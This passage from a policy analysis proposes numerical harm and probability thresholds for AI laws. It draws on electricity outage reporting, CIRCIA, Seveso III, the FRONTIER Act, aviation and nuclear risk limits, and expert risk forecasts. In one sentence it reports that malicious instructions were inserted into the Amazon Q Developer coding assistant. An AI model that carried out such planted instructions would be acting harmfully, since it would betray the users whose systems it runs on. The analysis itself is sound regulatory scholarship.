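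| Cyber event that interrupts the electrical system's operations, whatever its size | 1 hour |
| More than 50,000 customers without service for at least an hour | 6 hours |
| Cyber event that could affect the power system's adequacy or reliability | 6 hours |
| Attempt to compromise an important control system | End of the next day after the utility identifies it |

Megawatts are useful in the first hour because control room staff can see the loss on their instruments before anyone has counted customers. But the number of megawatts lost doesn't reliably show how many people have lost power, because the 300 megawatts in the first criterion would supply either roughly 250,000 average American homes or one large data center.

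The form has a lower threshold of 200 megawatts for utilities whose demand peaked at 3,000 megawatts or less in the previous year. The same loss may be much more serious for a small utility than for a large one. Utilities have longer to report these smaller losses, normally until the end of the next business day.

The department's public log for 2019, the *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2019), has enough information to roughly estimate an outage's person-hours. Severe weather cut power to 133,200 customers in North and South Carolina, starting at 5:30 a.m. on January 13. Utilities restored service by 5:00 p.m. on January 15, 59.5 hours later. If every customer had waited until the end, the loss would have been 7.9 million customer-hours. If utilities reconnected customers at a steady rate, it was about half that. A customer is an account, which can be an apartment or a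 factory. Assuming 2.5 people per account, the steady rate gives about 10 million person-hours.

The estimate is rough because the log has only one customer count and a start and end time. A statute that relied on person-hours should require utilities to record every few hours how many customers still lacked service. Most could probably do this from their outage records.

By this calculation, one winter storm exceeded the Seveso threshold by a factor of about 10,000. A legislature could use years of such records to choose a threshold that ordinary storms rarely reach, and cite that rarity as its reason.

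### The CIRCIA rule has no numbers for harm

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers many more services, but regulators have not set numerical thresholds for harm under it. It will require companies in 16 sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

These duties aren't in effect yet. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent its final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and that the review was still pending on November 11. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The final text isn't public, so the 2024 proposal is the best guide to its contents.

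In the proposed rule, CISA (2024) defined a substantial cyber incident as one that leads to any of four results:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operations
- a disruption of the company's ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorized access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider

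Whether a loss is substantial depends on factors such as its type, volume, impact and duration, none of which has a numerical threshold. A fact sheet from CISA (2024) gives examples instead. An attack that makes services unavailable to customers for an "extended period" would probably count, while one that briefly takes down an unimportant public website probably wouldn't. A bank whose customers couldn't reach their accounts for three hours would have to guess which example its outage resembled. CISA encourages companies that are unsure to report anyway or to contact the agency.

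The proposal has two advantages over the American definition of critical infrastructure: it depends on what happened, and it doesn't require the affected system to be critical. Some commenters wanted CISA to limit reports to critical systems. CISA declined, partly because companies would have had to decide in advance which systems those were, and partly because an attack on an ordinary business system can do just as much damage.

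This choice matters because officials classify so much of the economy as critical infrastructure. Mittelsteadt points out that the official sectors include office buildings, casinos and perfume makers. He considers that breadth fairly harmless in a reporting law but a poor basis for heavier AI regulation. Measuring lost service would reduce the problem, because an attack on a perfume factory wouldn't interrupt an essential service such as water.

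Under CISA's proposal, an incident counts only if it has an actual impact, so putting a company at imminent risk isn't enough. But the agency would typically treat an intruder's persistent access to a system as a substantial loss of confidentiality, even if the system kept working. In January 2024, the FBI's director reported that the United States had disrupted a Chinese operation to plant malware that could shut down water, transportation and energy facilities. The malware hadn't interrupted service, but a utility that found it would probably have to report it under the proposal.

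Without numerical thresholds, it is hard to predict how many reports companies will file. CISA estimated at least 210,000 by 2033, but the law firm Morrison Foerster expected far more (*CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities*). At public meetings in June 2026, several participants warned that companies would flood the agency with reports of little value. CISA repeatedly asked these critics for specific wording and objective criteria, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026).

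If each of the 16 sectors needed as many such criteria as electricity has on Form DOE-417, CISA would have to write more than 400. A more practical rule might set thresholds by number of customers and hours of disruption for services that have customers, such as water and telephones, and keep the adjectives for everything else.

### Two outages compared

The tests give very different results for a blackout and a failure of hospital payments. The first event below is the invented attack that cuts power to 300,000 homes. In the second, also invented, ransomware shuts down a company that handles payments for 500 hospitals. For 14 days, the hospitals go without $50 million a day in their usual payments but continue to treat patients.

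| Test | Blackout | Payments outage |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso III's measure of lost service | 36 million person-hours, against a threshold of 1,000 | Zero, because payments aren't a listed service |
| Form DOE-417 | Report within an hour, because a cyberattack interrupted operations | Not covered |
| CIRCIA proposal | Almost certainly substantial | Almost certainly substantial for the payments company, and for hospitals whose business it disrupts |
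| SB 53's harm figures | Not met | Not met |

Seveso III wouldn't legally apply to either event unless it involved an accident with dangerous substances. The table uses only its unit of measurement.

The payments outage is difficult to score because most of the harm comes from late payment. By the end of the outage, the hospitals are waiting for $700 million, most of which they will eventually receive. Counting the whole sum as damage would exaggerate the loss, but ignoring it would also be wrong, because a hospital with 60 days of cash can wait, while one with 10 days may miss payroll and stop admitting patients.

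A better measure would be the number of days on which hospitals had to turn patients away, or the number of payments still overdue after a fixed period. Hospitals could report the first figure, and regulators could check the second against the payment company's records. Both would take longer to establish than the number of homes without power, so an early report should be due when the payment system goes down, and the figures should follow later.

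### Colonial Pipeline

The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 shows how serious an event can be even if it causes few countable deaths. DarkSide, a hacker group based in Russia, locked the company's billing systems, and the company shut down its pipeline, a major fuel route. Drivers lined up for gasoline and prices surged. Mittelsteadt describes CIRCIA as Congress's reaction to the disaster. But CISA cites the SolarWinds and Kaseya attacks, in which hackers reached many organizations through their software suppliers, as major reasons for the law.

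Counting deaths or property damage would miss most of what made the Colonial Pipeline attack important, because the hackers locked some computers and left the pipe intact. Counting person-hours without fuel doesn't work well either, because motorists don't all lose gasoline at once, as they lose electricity in a blackout. Some have a full tank and others run out the next morning. Panic buying can also empty a gas station that would otherwise have had enough fuel.

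A statute could define the size of a fuel disruption as the share of a region's normal supply that stops arriving, multiplied by the number of days. A region that lost 40% of its gasoline supply for five days would be short by two days' supply. Officials could calculate this quickly because pipeline operators and fuel terminals already measure what they deliver. They would still need to consider reserves, because a two-day shortfall hardly matters where storage tanks hold enough for three weeks.

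The Colonial Pipeline attack also shows why a clause should cover loss of service, regardless of which system the attacker reaches. A law that counted only attacks on pipeline control equipment would not have covered this attack, which began with billing.

### Proxies for damage to national security

Some harm to national security can be measured as lost service, but the number of people affected is often a poor guide. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that an adversary doesn't need to cause a full blackout. In a conflict at sea, the adversary would probably target the AI systems that support ports, logistics and troop movements. A one-hour failure at a port during a deployment could matter more than a day-long power cut in a city, although far fewer people would notice it. Drafters therefore need other measures, but the obvious ones are all incomplete.

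The classification level of exposed information is the easiest measure of damage to national security to use, because an official has already judged how much harm disclosure would do. The agency that owns a document can confirm its marking. But the level doesn't show who received the document or how much they learned from it. A threshold based on the number of documents could also be misleading, since one Top Secret submarine plan may do more damage than ten thousand routine documents marked Confidential. Classification also misses unclassified private information, such as the weights of a frontier model. And an agency that wanted to use an emergency power would have a reason to defend a marking that was too high.

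The number of days a military or government function stops is probably the best proxy for damage to national security. It is close to the measure for infrastructure, and an inspector general could check it against duty logs and maintenance records. However, the same number of days can matter more or less depending on the circumstances. If a cyberattack prevents the navy from scheduling ship repairs for nine days, the severity depends on whether the country is at war and whether staff can do the work on paper. The measure also misses espionage, because a competent spy can steal information without interrupting the system.

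Counting breached systems would capture some espionage. CISA's proposed rule points out that an attack through a supplier can have national effects even when each victim suffers little harm. Each victim knows only about its own systems, so the agency can see how far such an attack has spread only if many victims report it.

But an attack with a high count can do very little harm. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. ARI reports that the compromised extension had 964,000 installations, and that the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. Measured by installations, this would look like one of the worst attacks of the year. A single breach can also be much more serious than a count would show. CISA notes that even brief access to a domain controller, a server that manages who can log in to a network, could be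 a substantial loss.

A statute could instead name the weapon capabilities that an adversary must not gain, such as the ability to make a particular nerve agent or disable a particular kind of radar. Evaluators could then test whether a model helps with a named task before it is released. The list would be much harder to apply after release, because intelligence agencies might be the only ones able to verify that a foreign government had gained a capability, and they might take years to find out. They would also need to judge whether the government would have succeeded without the model. A list also leaves out weapons that nobody has thought of.

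The cost of recovery is the easiest proxy for an outsider to verify, since auditors can examine contracts and invoices. It works reasonably well when an attack destroys computers but badly when a spy reads secrets, because an agency can spend $50,000 repairing the flaw he used without undoing the disclosure. The cost can also overstate the damage. If an agency replaces ten-year-old computers with much better ones after an attack, part of the bill is for an upgrade it needed anyway.

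Combining these proxies into one score would require weights, and there is no obvious evidence for choosing them. Nobody can say, for example, how many lost days of ship repairs equal one stolen radar design. It would be simpler to use the proxies as separate triggers. A statute could require a report based on the number of systems breached or days of function lost, which people can observe early, and an official could consider the other proxies before issuing an order.

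### Can an official's finding replace a number?

Congress could also give up on measuring the damage and let a named official decide whether it was serious enough after considering a list of factors. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a Senate bill, would have used this method for a public database of AI incidents. According to Benesch's *New AI Security Bill Introduced to Improve Tracking and Processing* (2024), companies would have reported incidents voluntarily, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have decided which were "material" enough to include. It would have given priority to three kinds of incident:

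- those involving AI in critical infrastructure or safety-critical systems
- those that would have a severe or catastrophic effect on Americans or the economy
- those involving widely used AI systems

NIST could have followed these priorities without knowing how serious an incident had to be to count as material. A clear threshold hardly mattered when the decision affected only what went into a database, but it would be very important if the same finding allowed the government to withdraw a model from the market.

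Judicial review can't supply a missing threshold, though a judge can check whether the official considered each factor, had evidence and explained the decision. Judge Lin did this in the Anthropic case when she found no sign that officials had considered less intrusive measures. But suppose two officials consider the same factors after a three-day failure of a military supply network, and only one finds "serious" damage. If both explain themselves well, a judge could uphold either decision, and a developer couldn't have predicted which it would face.

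The finding would be more useful if the official had to establish facts that can be checked, including which function failed or was likely to fail, for how long, and what part the model played. An auditor can check a finding that "the navy could not schedule repairs at two bases for nine days", but not one that "national security suffered serious damage". A statute could bar an official from issuing an order unless a listed function had been lost for at least three days, but still let the official decide whether the circumstances justified one.

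Under Seveso III, member states must notify the Commission of accidents that meet the numerical criteria. They should also report smaller accidents and near misses that they consider "of particular technical interest". Officials can therefore add events to the list but can't leave out a large accident. This approach suits a reporting duty, where the greater danger is that officials never hear about something important, but it would suit a ban poorly because officials could extend the ban to cases below the threshold whenever they found the threshold inconvenient.

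However the statute uses discretion, it needs a deadline for the official's decision. Without one, an official can avoid a difficult decision by not making it, as the Treasury did after the Boston Marathon bombing. That may leave a dangerous model in use or keep a developer waiting for months. Congress could require a written finding within, say, ten days, even when the official finds that the damage was not serious enough.

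A small company could also run out of money before a court overturned a mistaken order. An early expiry date reduces this risk. The factual minimum does too, because the company's lawyers could challenge a claim about nine lost days much faster than a claim about serious damage.

### Would exact criteria help an attacker?

Publishing exact criteria might help an adversary. An attacker who knew that utilities report outages affecting more than 50,000 customers could try to keep an outage below that number. Attackers could also use a public list of the military functions whose loss counts as a national emergency to choose targets.

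The first concern isn't very persuasive for infrastructure. An attacker who deliberately cuts off fewer people does less damage, which is what the government wants. Form DOE-417 also has criteria based on an event's cause, so a utility would have to report a cyberattack that interrupted its operations, and do so within an hour, even if only 10,000 customers lost power. A series of small attacks could still stay below a numerical threshold for emergency powers, but Congress could require attacks from the same campaign to be counted together.

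The Department of Energy publishes its criteria and has released logs with the dates, areas and numbers of customers affected, but it can withhold details that could expose confidential business information or weaknesses in the grid. Fein and colleagues report that participants in CISA's meetings didn't want one agency to hold a large collection of reports on companies' system designs, security controls and unrepaired flaws. CISA acknowledged the concern and was willing to consider narrowing what companies must submit. Such a collection would be valuable to a hacker, but protecting it doesn't require keeping the reporting threshold secret.

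Keeping the threshold secret is easier to justify for espionage. If a foreign intelligence service knew that a response depended on the number of breached systems, it could take what it wanted from ten valuable ones and leave the rest alone. Using several proxies would make this harder, since the service would also have to avoid highly classified material and named weapon capabilities.

A statute could publicly set the threshold as the loss of a "listed defense function" for at least three days, and name the functions in a classified annex to keep the list of targets secret. Judges and congressional committees could read the annex, and officials could show the relevant parts to developers whose employees have security clearances. Everyone else would still know how long a failure must last to meet the threshold and what the government could do about it.

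The annex would also have drawbacks. A developer without cleared staff couldn't check whether its model threatened a listed function. The public wouldn't know how many entries the list had. The history of the Department of Homeland Security's asset database, which came to include petting zoos, suggests that such lists grow. Congress could limit the number of entries and require an outside auditor with clearance to review them every year.

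The annex should identify the functions but not change how much harm the statute requires. If officials could secretly reduce the threshold from three days to three hours, the published figure would be worthless. The government also should not punish a developer over a listed function unless it has first told the developer in writing that the function is listed.

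## How likely must the harm be?

A harm threshold, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, needs a probability threshold too, because almost any model has some chance of contributing to a disaster of that size. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance of helping someone kill 60 people within a year, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. A law that covers "a risk of more than 50 deaths" without giving a probability applies equally to both.

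Legislators can address likelihood by adding an adjective, by comparing the risk with the model's benefits, or by setting a number. American AI bills have used adjectives and, in one case, a comparison with benefits. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used numbers for decades.

### "Material" and "unreasonable"

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, cover only "foreseeable and material" risks. Researchers have warned for years that AI could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, so "foreseeable" probably excludes little, and most disputes would be about "material".

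"Material" could refer to probability alone or to probability and size together. If only probability counts, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths is as material as the same chance of 6 million deaths. If size also counts, the larger disaster becomes material at a much lower probability. The Supreme Court took the second approach for securities law in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), holding that whether an uncertain event, such as a possible merger, is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A court could sensibly read SB 53 the same way, but it would still have to decide how much risk is enough.

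SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act based their release bans on an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The best-known account of unreasonable risk comes from negligence law. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that someone is negligent for skipping a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause.

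Suppose a filter would halve the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That saves 0.05 expected deaths a year, worth $710,000 at the government's figure of $14.2 million per life. The developer should install the filter if it costs less than that per year. If the original chance was 1 in 100,000, the filter is worth only $71,000 a year. Applying the word "unreasonable" therefore still requires a probability estimate, which is left to a judge or jury, who may have to make it years after the release.

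### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The FRONTIER Act also has a test that mentions probability directly. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether they were achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The quoted phrase appeared earlier in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

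This test sets no upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass however dangerous it was. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year, or $1.42 billion at the official value, so the model passes easily. Yet 100 deaths is twice the bill's figure for a catastrophe. Some people would accept that exchange, as they accept deaths on the roads, but others would object that the benefits go mostly to the model's users while strangers share the danger.

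The definition also doesn't clearly require cheap precautions. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would halve the chance of that pandemic, saving an expected $710 million a year. Judge Hand's formula would require the safeguard, but under the bill the developer could reply that the benefits already outweigh the risk. British safety law avoids this result by requiring employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Koessler and colleagues explain that a company typically meets this standard when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics say the standard is vague and stifles innovation, but Congress could add it as a second condition alongside the comparison with benefits.

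Measuring the benefits would be hard too. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators derived an acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits from the aviation industry, measuring benefits by company revenue. Revenue would miss much of what AI might offer, such as advances in basic science. It could also exaggerate the benefit of a new model that takes customers from a nearly identical rival. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that existing models don't provide, so a developer would have a reason to count all the benefits but only the added risk.

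Each applicant for a verifier's license would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Two licensed verifiers could still estimate the same risk differently. A verifier has a reason to be cautious because it could lose its license if models it had approved fell short, but it also depends on developers for business. The Under Secretary could reduce the differences by requiring all verifiers to use the same method for estimating probability.

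### What an "imminent" risk triggers

The FRONTIER Act defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The risk must still be foreseeable and material, but the bill doesn't set a minimum probability or a period within which the harm must be likely.

The term matters at several points in the bill:

- If a verifier learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report, which must assess whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk.
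- The verifier's duty to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours applies only if the model fails the benefit test in a way that poses such a risk.
- The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, without the full written finding that a final order requires, and can skip advance notice to the developer if the danger is too close to allow it.

The verifier has to consider a model's benefits, but the Secretary doesn't. The model in the pandemic example would pass the verifier's test, but the Secretary could still suspend it after finding the risk material and impending. Omitting this requirement is defensible in the first days of an emergency, when there is no time to weigh benefits, but harder to defend for a final order, which the Secretary can renew every 90 days without limit. Congress could require the Secretary to consider the model's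 benefits before each renewal.

A developer would struggle to contest the Secretary's estimate. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A court generally can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, and can overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Even if the developer proved that the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100, the Secretary could reply that 1 in 10,000 is still material, since the law sets no minimum probability.

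Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must apply any published methods that bear on the finding. But the bill's section on emergency orders doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so an official who wanted more discretion could choose not to write them. A deadline for publishing a method would solve this.

The government, including the President, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only under the same section, so officials could not use another law to avoid the hearing and the expiry dates. However, an official with another legal power over the developer might avoid the section by describing the risk as grave but not imminent. A definition that stated a probability and a time period would make that harder.

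### Numbers in older safety regimes

Koessler and colleagues cite a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standard for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. The probability of such a failure should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure about every 20 years.

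Aviation regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the plane's systems had caused about a tenth of them. New designs were supposed to do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed there were 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that allowance among them.

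Engineers can support such small numbers because they can test a valve or sensor for thousands of hours and calculate how several parts might fail together. In June 2026, according to Khan, Anthropic proposed FAA-style testing of AI models and letting the government block those that fail. Evaluators can repeat a test on a model many times, but they can't observe thousands of terrorists trying to use it.

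The US nuclear safety goals compare the risk from a plant with dangers that people already face. For people living near a plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their chance of dying in other accidents. If 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the goal is a chance of no more than 1 in 2 million a year. There is a similar goal for cancer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements, so they mostly guide how rules are written.

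British nuclear regulators use two limits for the yearly risk of killing a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between the two limits as far as reasonably practicable.

A law also has to specify whether its limit applies to each scenario separately or to all of them together. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which allows about the same total risk. If an AI law allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe for each of three routes, a model could have a total risk of nearly 3 in 1,000. The limit also needs a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit companies' planning, but point out that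 a biological weapon can take several years to develop and might fall outside that period.

### Curves for deaths and frequency

Some regulators set a separate limit for each number of deaths. They draw a curve with the number of deaths, *N*, on one axis and the yearly frequency of events that kill at least that many people, *F*(*N*), on the other. A common form of the limit is

*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* / *N*^*a*.

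The constant *C* sets the overall strictness, and *a* sets how quickly the allowed frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. If *a* is 1, events that kill 1,000 people are allowed to happen a tenth as often as events that kill 100, and if *a* is 2, a hundredth as often. A regulator might choose 2 if it considers one disaster with 1,000 deaths worse than ten disasters with 100 deaths each.

Regulators disagree widely about how likely a harm of a given size should be allowed to be. Koessler and colleagues report a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British regulators treated anything above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators set that limit at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Part of the difference may come from the activities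 covered, but there is no single safety industry standard that an AI law could simply copy.

Suppose Congress adopted a curve through the British limit, with *a* equal to 1, and banned the release of any model whose risk was above it. That limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, so *C* is 0.1. For 50 deaths, the limit would be 0.1 divided by 50, or 1 in 500 a year.

Two teams estimate the chance that a new model will contribute, within a year, to an attack that kills at least 50 people. The first team estimates 1 in 200, which would make the release illegal, and the second estimates 1 in 2,000, which would make it legal. The teams agree about the law and about how many people the attack would kill, but the tenfold difference in their estimates determines whether the release is legal.

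The choice of curve can matter even more than the choice of team:

| Curve | Limit for 50 deaths | Estimate of 1 in 200 | Estimate of 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British limit, *a* = 1 | 1 in 500 | Illegal | Legal |
| British limit, *a* = 2 | 1 in 25 | Legal | Legal |
| Swiss limit, *a* = 1 | 1 in 50 million | Illegal | Illegal |

The second curve is more lenient here because both British curves pass through the same point at 1,000 deaths, and the steeper one allows more disasters with fewer deaths than that. A legislature that chose *a* = 2 to show its concern about large disasters could accidentally permit far more attacks that kill 50 people.

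### Capability thresholds as stand-ins

Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues propose using a probability limit mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model could lead to the harm and estimate the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. For ordinary release decisions, evaluators would test for that capability without having to re-estimate the risk each time.

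*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that some AI systems might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. The estimate applies to systems that raise the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that also produce significant results in a study of operational planning.

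Suppose the government decided that the chance must not exceed 0.3%, and that the risk rises in a straight line with the share of capable students. Each percentage point increase in that share would then add 0.05 percentage points of risk, so the capability threshold would be an increase of 4 percentage points. Evaluators could test for this by comparing a group of students given access to the model with a group that had none.

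Another version of the report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% for a similar increase in capability. With those figures, the threshold would be just under 2 percentage points. A modest revision to the estimates halves the threshold, so a model that added 3 points would exceed it under this version but not under the other. A capability threshold is easier to apply than a probability limit, but it still depends on the estimates used to set it.

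Koessler and colleagues recognize this, and want the probability limit to inform the capability threshold without determining it. Regulators would also consider expert judgment and ordinary principles of safe design, such as having more than one safeguard. A company might keep a capability threshold that seems too lenient if it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues would also let the probability limit be used directly as a second check, in case a capability threshold is wrong or out of date. A company that exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or regulator, or run more tests.

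They argue that a probability limit in a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a regulator treat biological and cyber risks equally strictly, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow ten times more risk in one field than in another. Setting the limit in advance also stops a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable after seeing an alarming estimate. They also suggest giving different steps of an attack to different assessors, because the company would still have a reason to produce a low estimate. One assessor might estimate the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it, so that neither controls the final figure.

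They also warn that if each developer counts only the danger its model adds to what it expects competitors to release, each could justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless.

### How far apart are real estimates?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates the expected yearly loss from each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Errors in these numbers also multiply, so if each of the four is twice what it should be, the estimated loss is 16 times what it should be.

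*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how such models connect a test result to a risk. Experts estimate each number separately for several levels of AI capability, giving a best guess and a range. Murray and colleagues tried this for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In a modified Delphi process, the experts made estimates, discussed their reasons and then estimated again.

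The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also varied in how well their stated uncertainty matched their distance from the group's average. One expert seems to have ignored the starting value and gave a figure a third as large, even though the question was about how much AI would help attackers.

The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. A developer facing a legal limit could therefore lower its apparent risk just by replacing human experts with simulated ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which develops a stricter way to evaluate simulated panels, cites earlier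 work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

The language model supplied the estimates of AI's effect for the other eight scenarios, and one expert checked them for implausible values. AI available in October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two. The reductions may be partly an artifact, because the simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. The models leave out new defenses and the developers' own safeguards.

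An expected yearly loss also doesn't measure the risk that SB 53 covers, because it is the same for 1,100 attacks that cost $1 million each as for one $1.1 billion attack, and only the $1.1 billion attack would pass the law's damage threshold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount, and that experts find extreme events especially hard to estimate.

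Estimates of biological risk are just as far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study in which 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems.

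A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts on a similar question, about an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. The same people had predicted the results of a randomized trial on whether language models help with laboratory work. The more accurate ones gave only slightly different outbreak forecasts from the rest, so using only their forecasts wouldn't have removed much of the disagreement.

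More test results may help. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start with an expert's estimate and update it as evidence arrives. If an expert starts at 1 in 1,000 and a test gives a result that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, the new estimate is about 1 in 250. But a second expert who started at 1 in 10,000 would move only to about 1 in 2,500. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of ten and fall on opposite sides of a limit of 1 in 500. Bringing them together would take a lot of evidence, or evidence that one expert had predicted much better than the other.

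### Should a law include a number anyway?

The case against a numerical probability threshold is that no one can yet show whether a developer has complied with it. Khan points out that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control, and argues that a duty to monitor a risk can't bind anyone until that risk can be measured. Because estimates depend on the forecaster, a company could lose a major product if it hired a pessimistic one. Precise figures might also make a guess look more scientific than it is, which would be a particular problem in court.

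When a statute leaves out the number, someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable. A company that releases a model has implicitly accepted some chance of disaster, as Koessler and colleagues point out, even if it never calculated that chance. An official who calls a risk "material" has compared it with some idea of how much is too much. A written limit lets voters and legislators see the choice and argue about it. Omitting one can also recreate the problem in *Johnson v. United States*, where it was unclear both how to estimate the risk and how much risk counted.

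The reply is stronger, because only the estimate is uncertain. Congress can decide that a 1 in 500 yearly chance of 50 deaths is too high without knowing whether any particular model exceeds that limit. But reasonable teams' estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more, so a law shouldn't punish a developer merely because someone else's estimate was above the limit. It could punish a developer for hiding an estimate, ignoring the required method or releasing a model without an estimate.

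A wide range of estimates doesn't always prevent a decision, either. The earlier curve based on the British limit would allow a disaster with 100,000 deaths once in a million years. The median expert thought that the specified AI capabilities would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that deadly, which is 12,000 times the limit. If one model accounted for only a hundredth of that increase, it would exceed the limit 120 times over, and it would still exceed it if the experts' estimate were 100 times too high. Congress might decide that a limit designed for transporting chemicals is too strict for AI, but that would be a judgment about values rather than forecasts.

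A statute could require the probability of harm to be estimated as a range and compared with a legal limit. If the whole range is above the limit, the developer would need better safeguards before release. If the range includes the limit, the developer would need more tests and a second set of assessors. Capability thresholds would remain the usual trigger, and the regulator would publish the probability estimates it used to set them.

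The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders need a numerical probability threshold more than its reporting duties do. Congress could, for example, define a risk as imminent if the chance of catastrophic harm within 90 days, the length of a final order, is at least 1 in 100. The Secretary would have to publish a range for the estimated probability and explain it. A loss of control or a theft of model weights could justify a short provisional order before anyone had estimated the probability.

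## How would tiers tied to quantified harm be written, and would they catch real incidents?

A law can tie consequences to the amount of harm, so that a small incident leads to a report, a larger one to added safeguards, and a very large one to an order to stop using the model. Frontier developers already grade danger in levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the developers' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But the levels mostly measure what a model can do, so they contain few harm figures that a legislature could copy.

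### Do developers put numbers on severe harm?

Two OpenAI documents define large-scale harm very differently. The *Preparedness Framework*, a safety policy last revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

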